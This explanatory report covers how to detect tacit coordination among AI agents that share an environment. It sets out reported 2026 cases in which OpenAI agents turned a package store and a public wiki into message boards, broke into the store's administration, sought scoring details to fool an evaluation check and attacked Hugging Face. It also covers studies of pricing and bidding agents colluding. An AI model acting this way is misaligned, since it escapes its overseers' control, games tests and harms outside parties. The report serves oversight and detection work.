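# Detecting Tacit Coordination Among AI Agents That Share an Environment

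## What it means for AI agents to coordinate through a shared environment

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act as well as answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, taking it, observing the outcome and repeating. Companies now run many agents in parallel, some on separate tasks and some on separate copies of one task. These agents often share an environment, meaning anything that more than one of them can read or change, such as a code repository, a cache of software packages, a website or a market. Through this environment, agents can come to act together by adjusting to one another without an agreement or an explicit message, which is called tacit coordination.

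Coordination through a shared environment is often useful, sometimes harmful, and hard to detect. In two cases from 2026, agents at OpenAI found one another through shared resources, an internal package store in one case and a public wiki in the other. Nobody had set up either one for this purpose. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the package store, counted about 1,200 agents there.

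### Four agents and one repository

In a hypothetical example, a company starts four coding agents, all copies of one model, in a single repository. Agent A is assigned to fix the login page, B to speed up the search function, C to rewrite the billing code and D to tidy the settings menu. The repository has 300 automated tests, which take forty minutes to run. Agent A creates a file, `quick_tests.txt`, listing twelve tests that finish within a minute, so that it can find them later. Agents B, C and D each list the directory, open the file and run those twelve tests. By evening, all four agents have submitted their work after running the same twelve tests out of 300.

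The file is an artifact, which is a lasting object in the shared environment. Directory names, web pages and posted prices are also artifacts. A left a trace when it created the file. A trace is a change that one agent makes to an artifact and that another agent can observe, whatever the first agent's reason for making it. A wrote the list as a note to itself, but B could still use it.

Some traces are even less deliberate. A forum post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, discusses what Anthropic noticed while running BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. Certain shopping sites turn every search query into a permanent page, even when no product matches it. Each agent that worked on the benchmark therefore left its queries on the public web, where later agents could find them, even though no agent had written a message to anyone. According to the post, Anthropic's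 account does not make clear whether the later agents searched differently as a result. A detector would have to establish this.

### Channel and coordination are separate questions

When people say that agents coordinated "without communicating", they can mean that information passed through an artifact rather than directly from agent to agent, or that no agent stated a proposal, request or instruction and the agents merely adjusted to what they observed. These two conditions vary independently, so there are four combinations.

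| | Explicit | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Agent A sends agent B a message: "You take search, I take login." | Agents A and B hand work back and forth by message, and their messages shrink into a shorthand that neither proposed. |
| **Through an artifact** | Agent A leaves a note in a file: "Skip the slow tests." | Two rival sellers' agents read each other's posted prices, and each follows the other's increases. |

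An overseer who watches only the messaging tool covers the top row, and one who searches all text for proposals and agreements covers the left-hand column. Neither would detect the price-followers or the list of twelve tests, which contains no request to anyone.

Reid and colleagues list another variety, steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals in innocent-looking output, such as word choice or the size of a bid. It belongs under "explicit" in the table because the agents do send a message, even though a text search will not find it.

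### Termites, wasps and a rival explanation

Biologists call coordination through traces *stigmergy*. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959, from the Greek *stigma* (sting) and *ergon* (work), to explain how termites rebuild a nest. Each insect seems to work on its own and pay little attention to its nestmates, yet the colony's building looks organised (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999, *A Brief History of Stigmergy*). Grassé's explanation was that the half-built nest supplies the cue. A particular shape triggers a particular building action, the action alters the shape, and the new shape triggers the next action, by the same termite or another. Grassé wrote that the work guides the worker, a line *Introduction to stigmergy* quotes in French. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, extended the idea from insects to agents in general,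 whose work leaves a trace in the environment that stimulates further work.

Before Grassé, the biologist Étienne Rabaud held a rival view, that paper wasps on a shared nest do not cooperate at all. He argued that each wasp responds to the same stimuli with the same reflexes, and his evidence was that a group builds only what a lone founding female would have built, but faster. Theraulaz and Bonabeau reject this as a general account of insects, because biologists have since documented many cases of real coordination. The form of Rabaud's argument is still sound, so anyone who monitors AI agents should check what one agent does alone before crediting the group with anything.

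In a complementary experiment from 1978, a researcher named Smith changed the trace that a solitary wasp was responding to, and the wasp's behaviour changed too. Smith waited until the wasp had partly built the mud funnel over its nest, then made a hole in the funnel's neck. The hole resembled the opening at which these wasps begin a funnel, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

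Computer scientists have used shared environments to coordinate programs for decades. *CodeCRDT* (2025) cites Linda, a 1985 system in which programs coordinate through a shared memory, and "blackboard" designs, in which they work from a shared record of the problem. For language-model agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as means of coordination.

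### Wanted coordination and collusion

Much of the coordination that happens through a shared environment is intended. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a software project that agents run through a shared board: testing agents report problems, other agents submit fixes, review agents decide which fixes to accept, and a managing agent assigns the work. A detector that raised an alarm whenever one agent acted on something another had left in the environment would constantly flag the project's normal work. OpenAI, in its 2026 technical report on the package-store case, also says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. It trains its models to use a collaboration tool it provides, whereas the agents in that case had improvised their own channel.

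Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants against the rules or interests of whoever set the task or runs the market. Ghaemi (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, defines it in the usual economic way, as coordination among competitors that harms third parties for the participants' benefit. For sellers' agents, the benefit is profit. A coding agent's gain is less obvious. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, an analysis of the wiki case, found no work in economics or multi-agent research that defines collusion for cases with no payoff. One workable reading is that the benefit is progress towards whatever the agent's instructions or scoring reward, which in the invented repository means finishing sooner.

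Even so, the four agents colluded only if somebody had required all 300 tests. Otherwise, the list is a useful shortcut. An overseer therefore has to write down which channels the agents may use, and for which purposes, before looking for collusion. The purposes matter because agents can use a permitted channel in a forbidden way. For the repository, the rule might be that agents may read every file and build on one another's finished code, but each agent must decide for itself which tests its own change needs and use the package cache only for packages.

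### Why agents' behaviour might match

Suppose the company did have such a rule. The overseer finds four agents and the same twelve tests. What produced the match?

The likelihood that agents match by chance is hard to judge by eye, because it depends on what they would have done without coordinating. If two agents each drew twelve of the 300 tests at random, they would draw the same twelve less than once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. But agents do not choose tests at random. If the testing program lists the tests by duration and every copy of the model takes the first dozen, their choices are certain to match even though no agent has influenced another. Such a match has a common cause, which is a shared influence, such as the same model or task, that makes agents act alike.

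Common causes are strong even among different models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model presumably agree more often. Lütje gives similarity from sharing a model as one rival explanation for the wiki agents' common formats, and concludes that the surviving records cannot rule it out.

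The third possibility is that one agent followed another's trace, so B would have run all 300 tests if A's file had not been there. In this case A influences B, but A would have behaved the same without B. In mutual adjustment, the agents influence each other. For example, B removes two tests from the list, A rereads the list and removes another, and by midnight the agents are running nine tests, although no agent alone would have run fewer than twelve.

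These cases are easy to confuse in real logs. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a small shared data store. The instructions described the store to each agent as its own scratch space. Two agents held complementary halves of one calculation. The other two had problems they could solve unaided, and in one run, both of these agents had to find the eighth term of a sequence. Both saved their answers under the name `eighth_term`, so the second overwrote the first. One agent then read back 77 where it had stored 52, noted that the value was wrong, and submitted 52. A log would show that this agent had read another's data, but the two agents had used the same name because their tasks were similar, and reading the data did not change the submitted answer.

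In that same run, each agent of the interdependent pair saved its own half, found the other half in the store, and submitted the correct product, 1,326, so influence ran both ways. The experiment did not measure whether either agent had written its half for the other's benefit. It did show that the pairs relied on the store to reach the joint answer. No pair reached it in the 1,214 runs that began with an empty store and in which no agent read another's entry. Models differed greatly in how often their agents read one another's entries. In the original laboratory's version, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 runs, and agents built on a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of 50.

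Several explanations can hold at once, and one can contribute to another. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* points out that agents facing the same question tend to phrase similar search queries, so their traces accumulate where the next agent is likely to look. Similar agents are therefore better placed to follow one another, and estimating how much of a match comes from their similarity and how much from following traces requires a mathematical model of the traces. A common cause can also do harm without any coordination. Reid and colleagues describe shoppers' agents that all switch supplier at the same small price cut, which can destabilise a market even though each agent decides independently.

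### Reading one transcript at a time

A common way to supervise agents is to have a person or another model read each agent's transcript, the record of its inputs, reasoning and actions. B's transcript would show it listing a directory, opening a file and running twelve tests, all ordinary steps. Unless B's reasoning mentions another agent, the reader would not learn who wrote the file, that C and D also opened it, or what B would have done without it.

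*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes a related problem, in which an agent can divide a harmful request among several sub-agents so that no single transcript amounts to the harm but all of them together do. The remedy is to merge the transcripts in chronological order, but only someone who controls all the agents can do that fully. In a market, no participant sees enough to spot a pattern across the population, a problem that Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap.

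In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat, a false belief spread through an empty file. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that later came across the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list, even as humans told them it did not exist. An agent that finds such a file and searches for its contents looks diligent if someone reads only that agent's transcript, but the mistake becomes clear when the reader connects the search to the file's origin.

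Connecting transcripts is much better for establishing which agent read another's file than why it did so. *Transect* (2026) reports an attempt to link reads of shared files to the agents that had written them, across 131 sessions. It yielded 922 records of access, of which 346 connected one sub-agent to another. Fixed rules and a judging model could assign a likely purpose to 364 of the 922 records, but the purpose of the other 558 remained unclear.

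### The order of work

An overseer who wants to know why agents act alike has to work in a certain order. Logging comes first, because nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards which agent read which version of a file. Next, the overseer applies Rabaud's question to software by running the agents in isolation, where none can see another's traces, and measuring how similar their behavior still is. With that baseline, the overseer can apply a screen, a quick and simple statistical test that proves nothing alone but picks out cases worth closer study. The overseer then intervenes in those cases, much as Smith did with the funnel, by removing the list of twelve tests or substituting a different twelve and checking whether B's choice of tests changes too. Close reading of the artifacts and the agents' reasoning comes after that, since a reader who already suspects coordination will find intent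 in a file named `quick_tests.txt` whether or not there was any. Finally, the overseer decides whether the agents broke the rules on channels and purposes, and what to do about it.

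## Two cases from 2026: OpenAI agents writing to a package store and a public wiki

Security alarms led people to the OpenAI agents' activity in the package store. On the wiki, the earliest sign that anyone had noticed the agents is that the site's administrator was deleting their pages. Nobody discovered either case by testing for coordination, but both left a long written record, so readers can compare the evidence that was available with what people noticed and what they concluded from it.

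### From stray files to a message board

The package store ran on Artifactory, a commercial program that keeps copies of software packages so that agents can install them without connecting to the internet. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login for it. The agents had separate tasks and OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but Artifactory does not separate one user's activity from another's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that an agent that looked through the cache could see what other agents had fetched. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

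The earliest traces were stray files rather than messages, and OpenAI dates the first to 20 April. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried to use the store to reach online documents it needed but could not access. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that some other agent might have it, and saved a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes of this kind and adding their own, and over time the notes became a message board. The shared login let agents write there without breaking in. OpenAI does not connect the stray files with the note, and the agent that wrote the note may never have seen them.

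In a later review of its training runs, OpenAI found the same progression in other shared services. An agent would write something down as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find it, infer that other agents were using the service, and sometimes start using it to collaborate. The list of twelve tests in the hypothetical repository could have become a message board the same way.

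### What OpenAI's staff noticed

People at OpenAI came across the agents' activity in the store at least four times.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. | OpenAI's report mentions no action. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries one network port after another to see which respond. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
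| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the store. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs of a takeover at administrator level. | They took the store offline, withdrew the shared login and brought up a fresh copy. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19–20 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of access rights connected with the store. | They stopped the tests and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. |

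The shutdown came 69 days after the first note. Side effects set off all three alarms in June and July: a network scan, an overloaded server and odd use of access rights. None of the alarms checked whether agents were reading one another's files. If the agents had only swapped answers at a modest rate, probably none of the alarms would have gone off.

Better alarms would not have been enough, however. The responders on 27 June correctly identified the message board, but the run continued. According to OpenAI, a week later the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of the significance of agents talking to each other. The repairs of 5 and 6 July therefore addressed only the break-in. They closed the routes the agents had used to gain control of the store, but by 8 July the agents had a new board.

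Luck also played a part in the last step. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored until 20 July, while following up the previous day's alarm. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it says that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

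Almost all the evidence for May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR to cover 26 June to 13 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before the store's rebuild. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics of that arrangement, including the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thought OpenAI's terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. METR took no payment and considers its conclusions sound for the period it studied.

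### The second board

The fresh copy of Artifactory started with an empty cache, so agents could no longer find the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the model behind the new board during the weeks when the old board was in use, and the wipe did not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI believes that agents got the idea of improvising a channel from training with its official collaboration tool, and that they were then rewarded in training for using such channels. Training was therefore a common cause, in the sense used earlier, and could lead agents to a message board again with no old trace to follow.

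METR had the agents' reasoning for this period, which shows how the new board emerged. On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 was searching the store for anything that might help with its test. It found that it could create directories in the cache and made several to see what would happen. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that many other agents were using the same store. It then created a directory whose name was a message asking for ideas: `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. PHASEONE10841 did not know that similar agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier that same day.

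Three hours after that first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 users of the main board had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. All of these agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored answers so that they could fool a check on their methods that they had read about, but OpenAI was not running that check.

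The attack is also the best evidence from either case that a board changed what agents did. Among agents already on the board, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents changed course within hours of one another, though many had been working on their tasks for a day or more. Having the same model and similar tasks might have led each of them to think of Hugging Face independently, but it does not explain that timing.

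### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI found two predictors of participation. The first was task difficulty. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. With each task counted once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

According to METR, an agent with an impossible task looks for another way to pass, and the package store was one of the few things it could reach. The notes from May fit this explanation, since the agent that asked for the protein file also had a task it could not complete as set. Impossible tasks are another common cause of the agents' behavior, and they put agents within reach of one another's traces.

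The second predictor was reasoning effort. OpenAI gave agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which a model works through a problem, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part. This may be because a longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board, rather than because more reasoning makes it more inclined to collaborate. The two predictors are also hard to separate, because an agent that cannot solve its task is likely to use up its whole budget.

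The choice of model may have mattered too. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Outsiders cannot tell which model's agents were more likely to join without knowing how many of each OpenAI launched.

Both predictors help an overseer decide where to look, though neither is evidence of coordination by itself. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the participants were a small minority. Suppose there were 30,000 agents (an invented figure), spread evenly over the tasks, and 1,200 of them used the board. A reviewer who read 20 random transcripts would have a 44% chance of seeing no participant. If the reviewer instead drew all 20 from the unsolved tasks, and 93% of participants had such a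 task, that chance would fall to about 2%.

### The wiki

The second case began in the same weeks, with agents that had to look up answers on the web within a time limit, usually five questions in a row with pauses in between. They could read web pages, and OpenAI had tried to prevent them from writing anything, but they found a way. Most of what they wrote went to DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming site that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade.

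Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published the story on 4 September, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They date the first attempt to edit a public wiki to 11 May, one day before the first note in the package store. The agents first succeeded in editing DSE wiki on 24 May, when they posted lists of links useful for their tasks. On 16 June, activity jumped and agents began posting explicit messages, asking one another for answers and pooling their results. As in the package store, the more ambiguous traces came first. An agent might post a list of links for its own later use, to test whether it could write, or to help others, and the page would look the same in each case.

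The researchers found about 18,000 posts. Nearly 17,000 of them were edits to DSE wiki, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents gave themselves 3,700 names. That is not a count of agents, because one agent could use several names, and some posed as the site's moderators.

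By 19 June, the wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages. One agent noticed and made a backup page. TechSpot reports that the outside researchers uncovered the activity in late August, about two months after it ended. They could still read most of it by rebuilding the deleted pages from the edit history, because DSE wiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters. They had no access to the agents' reasoning and could not tell whether the agents had been in training or in a test.

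At first, the link to OpenAI was circumstantial. Nolan reports that roughly half the account names referred to the company, but anyone could have chosen those names. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many others use. OpenAI confirmed the link on 5 September, when it said that its agents had written to several internet sites.

### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

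The researchers also concluded that OpenAI had found the wiki in June. The first visits from internet addresses related to the company came on 21 June. Agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, visits came from 33 OpenAI-related addresses.

The run might have been due to end on 22 June anyway, so the timing alone is weak evidence. The burst of visits four days later is harder to explain unless people at OpenAI were looking into something they already knew about. Nolan adds that Reuters, which broke the story, spoke to unnamed employees who had known for weeks.

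OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the June date in its reply, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The company said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already made public, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. The reply implies that OpenAI knew about the incident before the researchers published, but the company did not say how long before.

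If the researchers are right, people at OpenAI were examining one improvised message board on 26 June, the day before its on-call staff decided that a run using another could continue. There is no record of whether the on-call staff and the people examining the first board knew of each other's work. The researchers think the wiki agents were probably a different group from those in the package store, so finding one group would not have exposed the other. But if the on-call staff had known about the first board, they would have known that the second was not an isolated case.

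More sites turned up within days. Fortune (2026) describes a chemistry wiki to which agents had made nearly 30 edits, and text-sharing pages where they had traded more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded tens of thousands of requests from agents, which contained the text of their database queries. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a further case, which OpenAI itself disclosed in September. Agents whose instructions limited them to local files could not open each other's files, so they passed them through public websites.

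### Plain messages in unwatched places

Very little of this was tacit, and most of it belongs in the "explicit, through an artifact" cell of the table in the previous section. METR sorted the main board's messages by their wording and counted 37,386 that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, and 3,810 that dealt with coordination, such as telling others to hold off. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The messages are clipped and full of abbreviations, but they are in English. The agents began them with "zz" so that they would appear first in a listing, and anyone who opened that listing would have seen them.

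The files are a partial exception. They dominated the board by number of entries, because agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and stored each piece as a separate name. The names looked like gibberish, but the encoding was generally standard, and METR could decode about three quarters of the files. Hidden signals may also have existed, and neither investigation would necessarily have found them. The two cases show that agents can run a large operation in plain text if nobody reads the place where they write. They are poor evidence about whether agents can coordinate covertly, or merely by adjusting to each other.

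Some adjustment of that quieter kind did occur. Forlini quotes the reasoning of an agent that had read notes in Artifactory from other agents about a task they could not finish. "They concur impossible!" it wrote, and it decided that its own answer was probably incomplete too. Nobody had asked it to give up. It treated the notes as independent confirmation, although the agreement may have had a common cause.

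The spread of mailboxes on the main board is a more complicated example. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes a fourth agent looked at it and copied the idea. From the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that the second mailbox was probably a fresh invention and that the fourth was the earliest clear copy it could find. A list of directories and times alone would have suggested that the practice spread from agent to agent from the start.

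## When pricing and bidding agents coordinate without talking

Markets are the best-studied case of agents coordinating only by adjusting to one another's behavior, rather than by writing to one another as the OpenAI agents mostly did. Sellers must post prices to trade, and every rival reads those prices, so agents in a simulated market can still influence one another after researchers remove every other channel.

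In a simulated market, researchers can also calculate what independent sellers would charge, because they write the formula for how customers respond to prices. They can then compare that with what the agents charge. Nobody can do the same calculation for how many of 300 tests four independent coding agents ought to run. But the simplifications that make the calculation possible also make the market less realistic. Nearly all the evidence on language-model sellers comes from simulated markets with two to ten agents, usually with a formula in place of customers.

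### The profit-gain index

Economists place a market's outcome between two benchmarks. At the competitive benchmark, called the Nash equilibrium, no seller could earn more in the current period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly benchmark is the price that a single owner of all the sellers would choose. The profit-gain index measures how far the sellers have moved from one towards the other:

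index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 to produce a unit. Each seller earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If the four sellers earned 0.14 on average, the index would be 0.06 / 0.12, or 0.5, meaning that they had captured half of the extra profit a cartel could earn.

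The index can be low even when prices are high. If all four sellers charged 3.00, which is more than a monopolist would charge, most customers would buy nothing, each seller would earn about 0.03, and the index would be about −0.4. Lee therefore reports prices alongside profits. Some other researchers calculate a similar index from prices alone, or report the percentage by which prices exceed the competitive level, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable.

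### How a price cut can be punished

In standard economic theory, sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Suppose Lee's four sellers all charge 2.05, and one cuts its price to 1.50. It takes customers from the others and earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, while each rival's profit falls to 0.08. The rivals see the new price and cut theirs. Suppose all four then charge the competitive price of 1.33 for two periods, earning 0.08 each, before prices climb back to 2.05.

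The seller that cut its price gained 0.14 in one period and then lost 0.12 in each of the next two, for a net loss of 0.10. The low prices after the cut are the punishment, and the later return to high prices is the reward. A seller that expects this response has a reason not to cut its price. The sellers don't need to exchange messages, because each can infer the others' behaviour from their prices.

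If the threat of punishment deters every price cut, no punishment occurs, and an observer sees only steady high prices, which could have other causes. To find out whether rivals would punish a price cut, someone has to lower a price and see how they respond.

### What Q-learning programs learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran that test on Q-learning programs, a kind of AI much simpler than a language model. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each possible price. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation, and the program updates the estimate each time it does so. The simulated market had two sellers and 15 possible prices. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 rows. The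 programs often chose prices at random at first, but did so less over time.

The programs could not send each other messages, yet they reached an index of about 0.85. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices over the next few periods. The researchers interpreted this as reward and punishment.

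*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that the programs needed about a million periods to learn, which would take 114 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. It also found that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs.

A more serious objection is that the high prices may result from a failure to learn. As a program stops experimenting, it visits fewer and fewer situations, so the rest of its table still holds mostly starting values. Two programs could then stay at a high price because neither has learned that it would earn more at a different one.

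Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this with 1,024 pairs of programs. They first reproduced the original pattern. After a forced cut, both prices returned to where they had been in 98% of pairs, within about five periods on average. They then ran further tests on the same programs with learning switched off:

- They forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by lowering its own price, just as it did after a cut. A strict punisher might respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this result is not decisive alone.
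- They started each pair from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, prices always ended up in the same place, so they would have returned after any disturbance, whatever the rival's response was for.
- They paired programs that had trained with different partners. An index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
- They calculated the best possible plan against each partner. A single cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts, but the best plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average.

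The programs therefore deterred clumsy price cuts but would have lost to a well-planned one, which neither ever tried. Finer price steps also weakened the effect, as one would expect if too little experimenting caused it. With the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200.

For Q-learning in this particular market, there is a strong case that the high prices come from a learning failure. The prices are still high, though, and a test that looked only for punishment could miss a pair of sellers whose prices were two thirds of the way to the monopoly level.

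### Language models and the wording of instructions

Language models can coordinate without a million periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market modelled on the Q-learning one. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was an AI. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes.

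The researchers compared two wordings, with 21 runs of each. The "profit" wording repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" wording encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to substantially higher prices and to total profits close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting wording, sellers earned an average of 28.6 each, compared with a competitive profit of 22.3 and a monopoly profit of 33.8, which gives an index of about 0.55.

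The undercutting wording changed what the agents did with knowledge they already had. When the researchers asked agents given the profit wording whether a lower price would sell more, the agents said yes 20 times out of 20. Neither wording would look suspicious to a manager who reviewed it.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average profit was 27.2, an index of about 0.43. The newer model was much better at reasoning, but competition still did not eliminate the extra profit.

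The wording of agents' instructions also affected profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents each kept profits of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

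Agents can also coordinate by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell and came to specialise without messaging each other directly. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation would occur without coordination, since a cheaper producer sells more anyway, so here too the observed behaviour has to be compared with that benchmark.

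### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Fish and colleagues found some signs of reward and punishment. With the profit wording, an agent's price tended to be about 1 cent lower when its rival's previous price had been 10 cents lower. They also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Worry about a price war can therefore keep prices up, but this test doesn't show whether the rival would have started one.

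Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested enforcement directly by copying a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and random draws. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price for one period, then compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1, meaning it matched the full cut.

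Even a seller that cares only about its current profit will lower its price when a rival does. Tran and Yu calculate that it would match 29% to 44% of the cut, and they count a response as punishment only if it exceeds that baseline and the cut is unprofitable. Fish and colleagues found a response of 1 cent for every 10 cents, which is below the baseline and therefore weak evidence of punishment. However, figures from ordinary play and from forced cuts are not strictly comparable.

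Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for profitable choices, to train a small language model against three kinds of rival. Afterwards, they paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The figures are from one training run for each kind of rival.

| Rival during training | What the agent learned | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Charge a fixed markup | 0.10 | 0.00 |
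| A seller that copies the agent's last price | Keep the price high and ignore cuts | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A seller that undercuts | Keep the price high and match cuts | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Two of these pairs earned nearly the full monopoly profit, but only the pair trained against an undercutting seller would have defended it. Without a forced price cut, the two pairs could not be told apart by their profits. Even that defense was weak, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs, and in further tests price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

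Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested as sellers without this extra training, only one punished at all. Several kept prices high through habits that had little to do with their rivals. Multiplying all the money amounts by ten should not change a strategy, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's price index from 1.86 to 0.98. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full when given the instructions from Fish and colleagues, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

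Habit was even clearer in a simulated asset market, where a trained agent learned to order exactly as many units as the value in its instructions. When there was plenty of other trading, this habit earned the agents as much as a cartel would. But they did not respond to one another's orders, and an agent trading alone behaved the same way. Rabaud's argument about wasps fits these traders well, although it fails for most insects.

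### Who leads and who profits

Most experiments give every seller the same model. Lee tested four models in the four-seller market, using each model for all four sellers, each pair of models with two sellers per model, and all four models together. Each model was the cheapest its company offered, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times for 200 periods.

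| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest index and the highest price. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so an overseer who looked only at profits would have concluded that they were competing.

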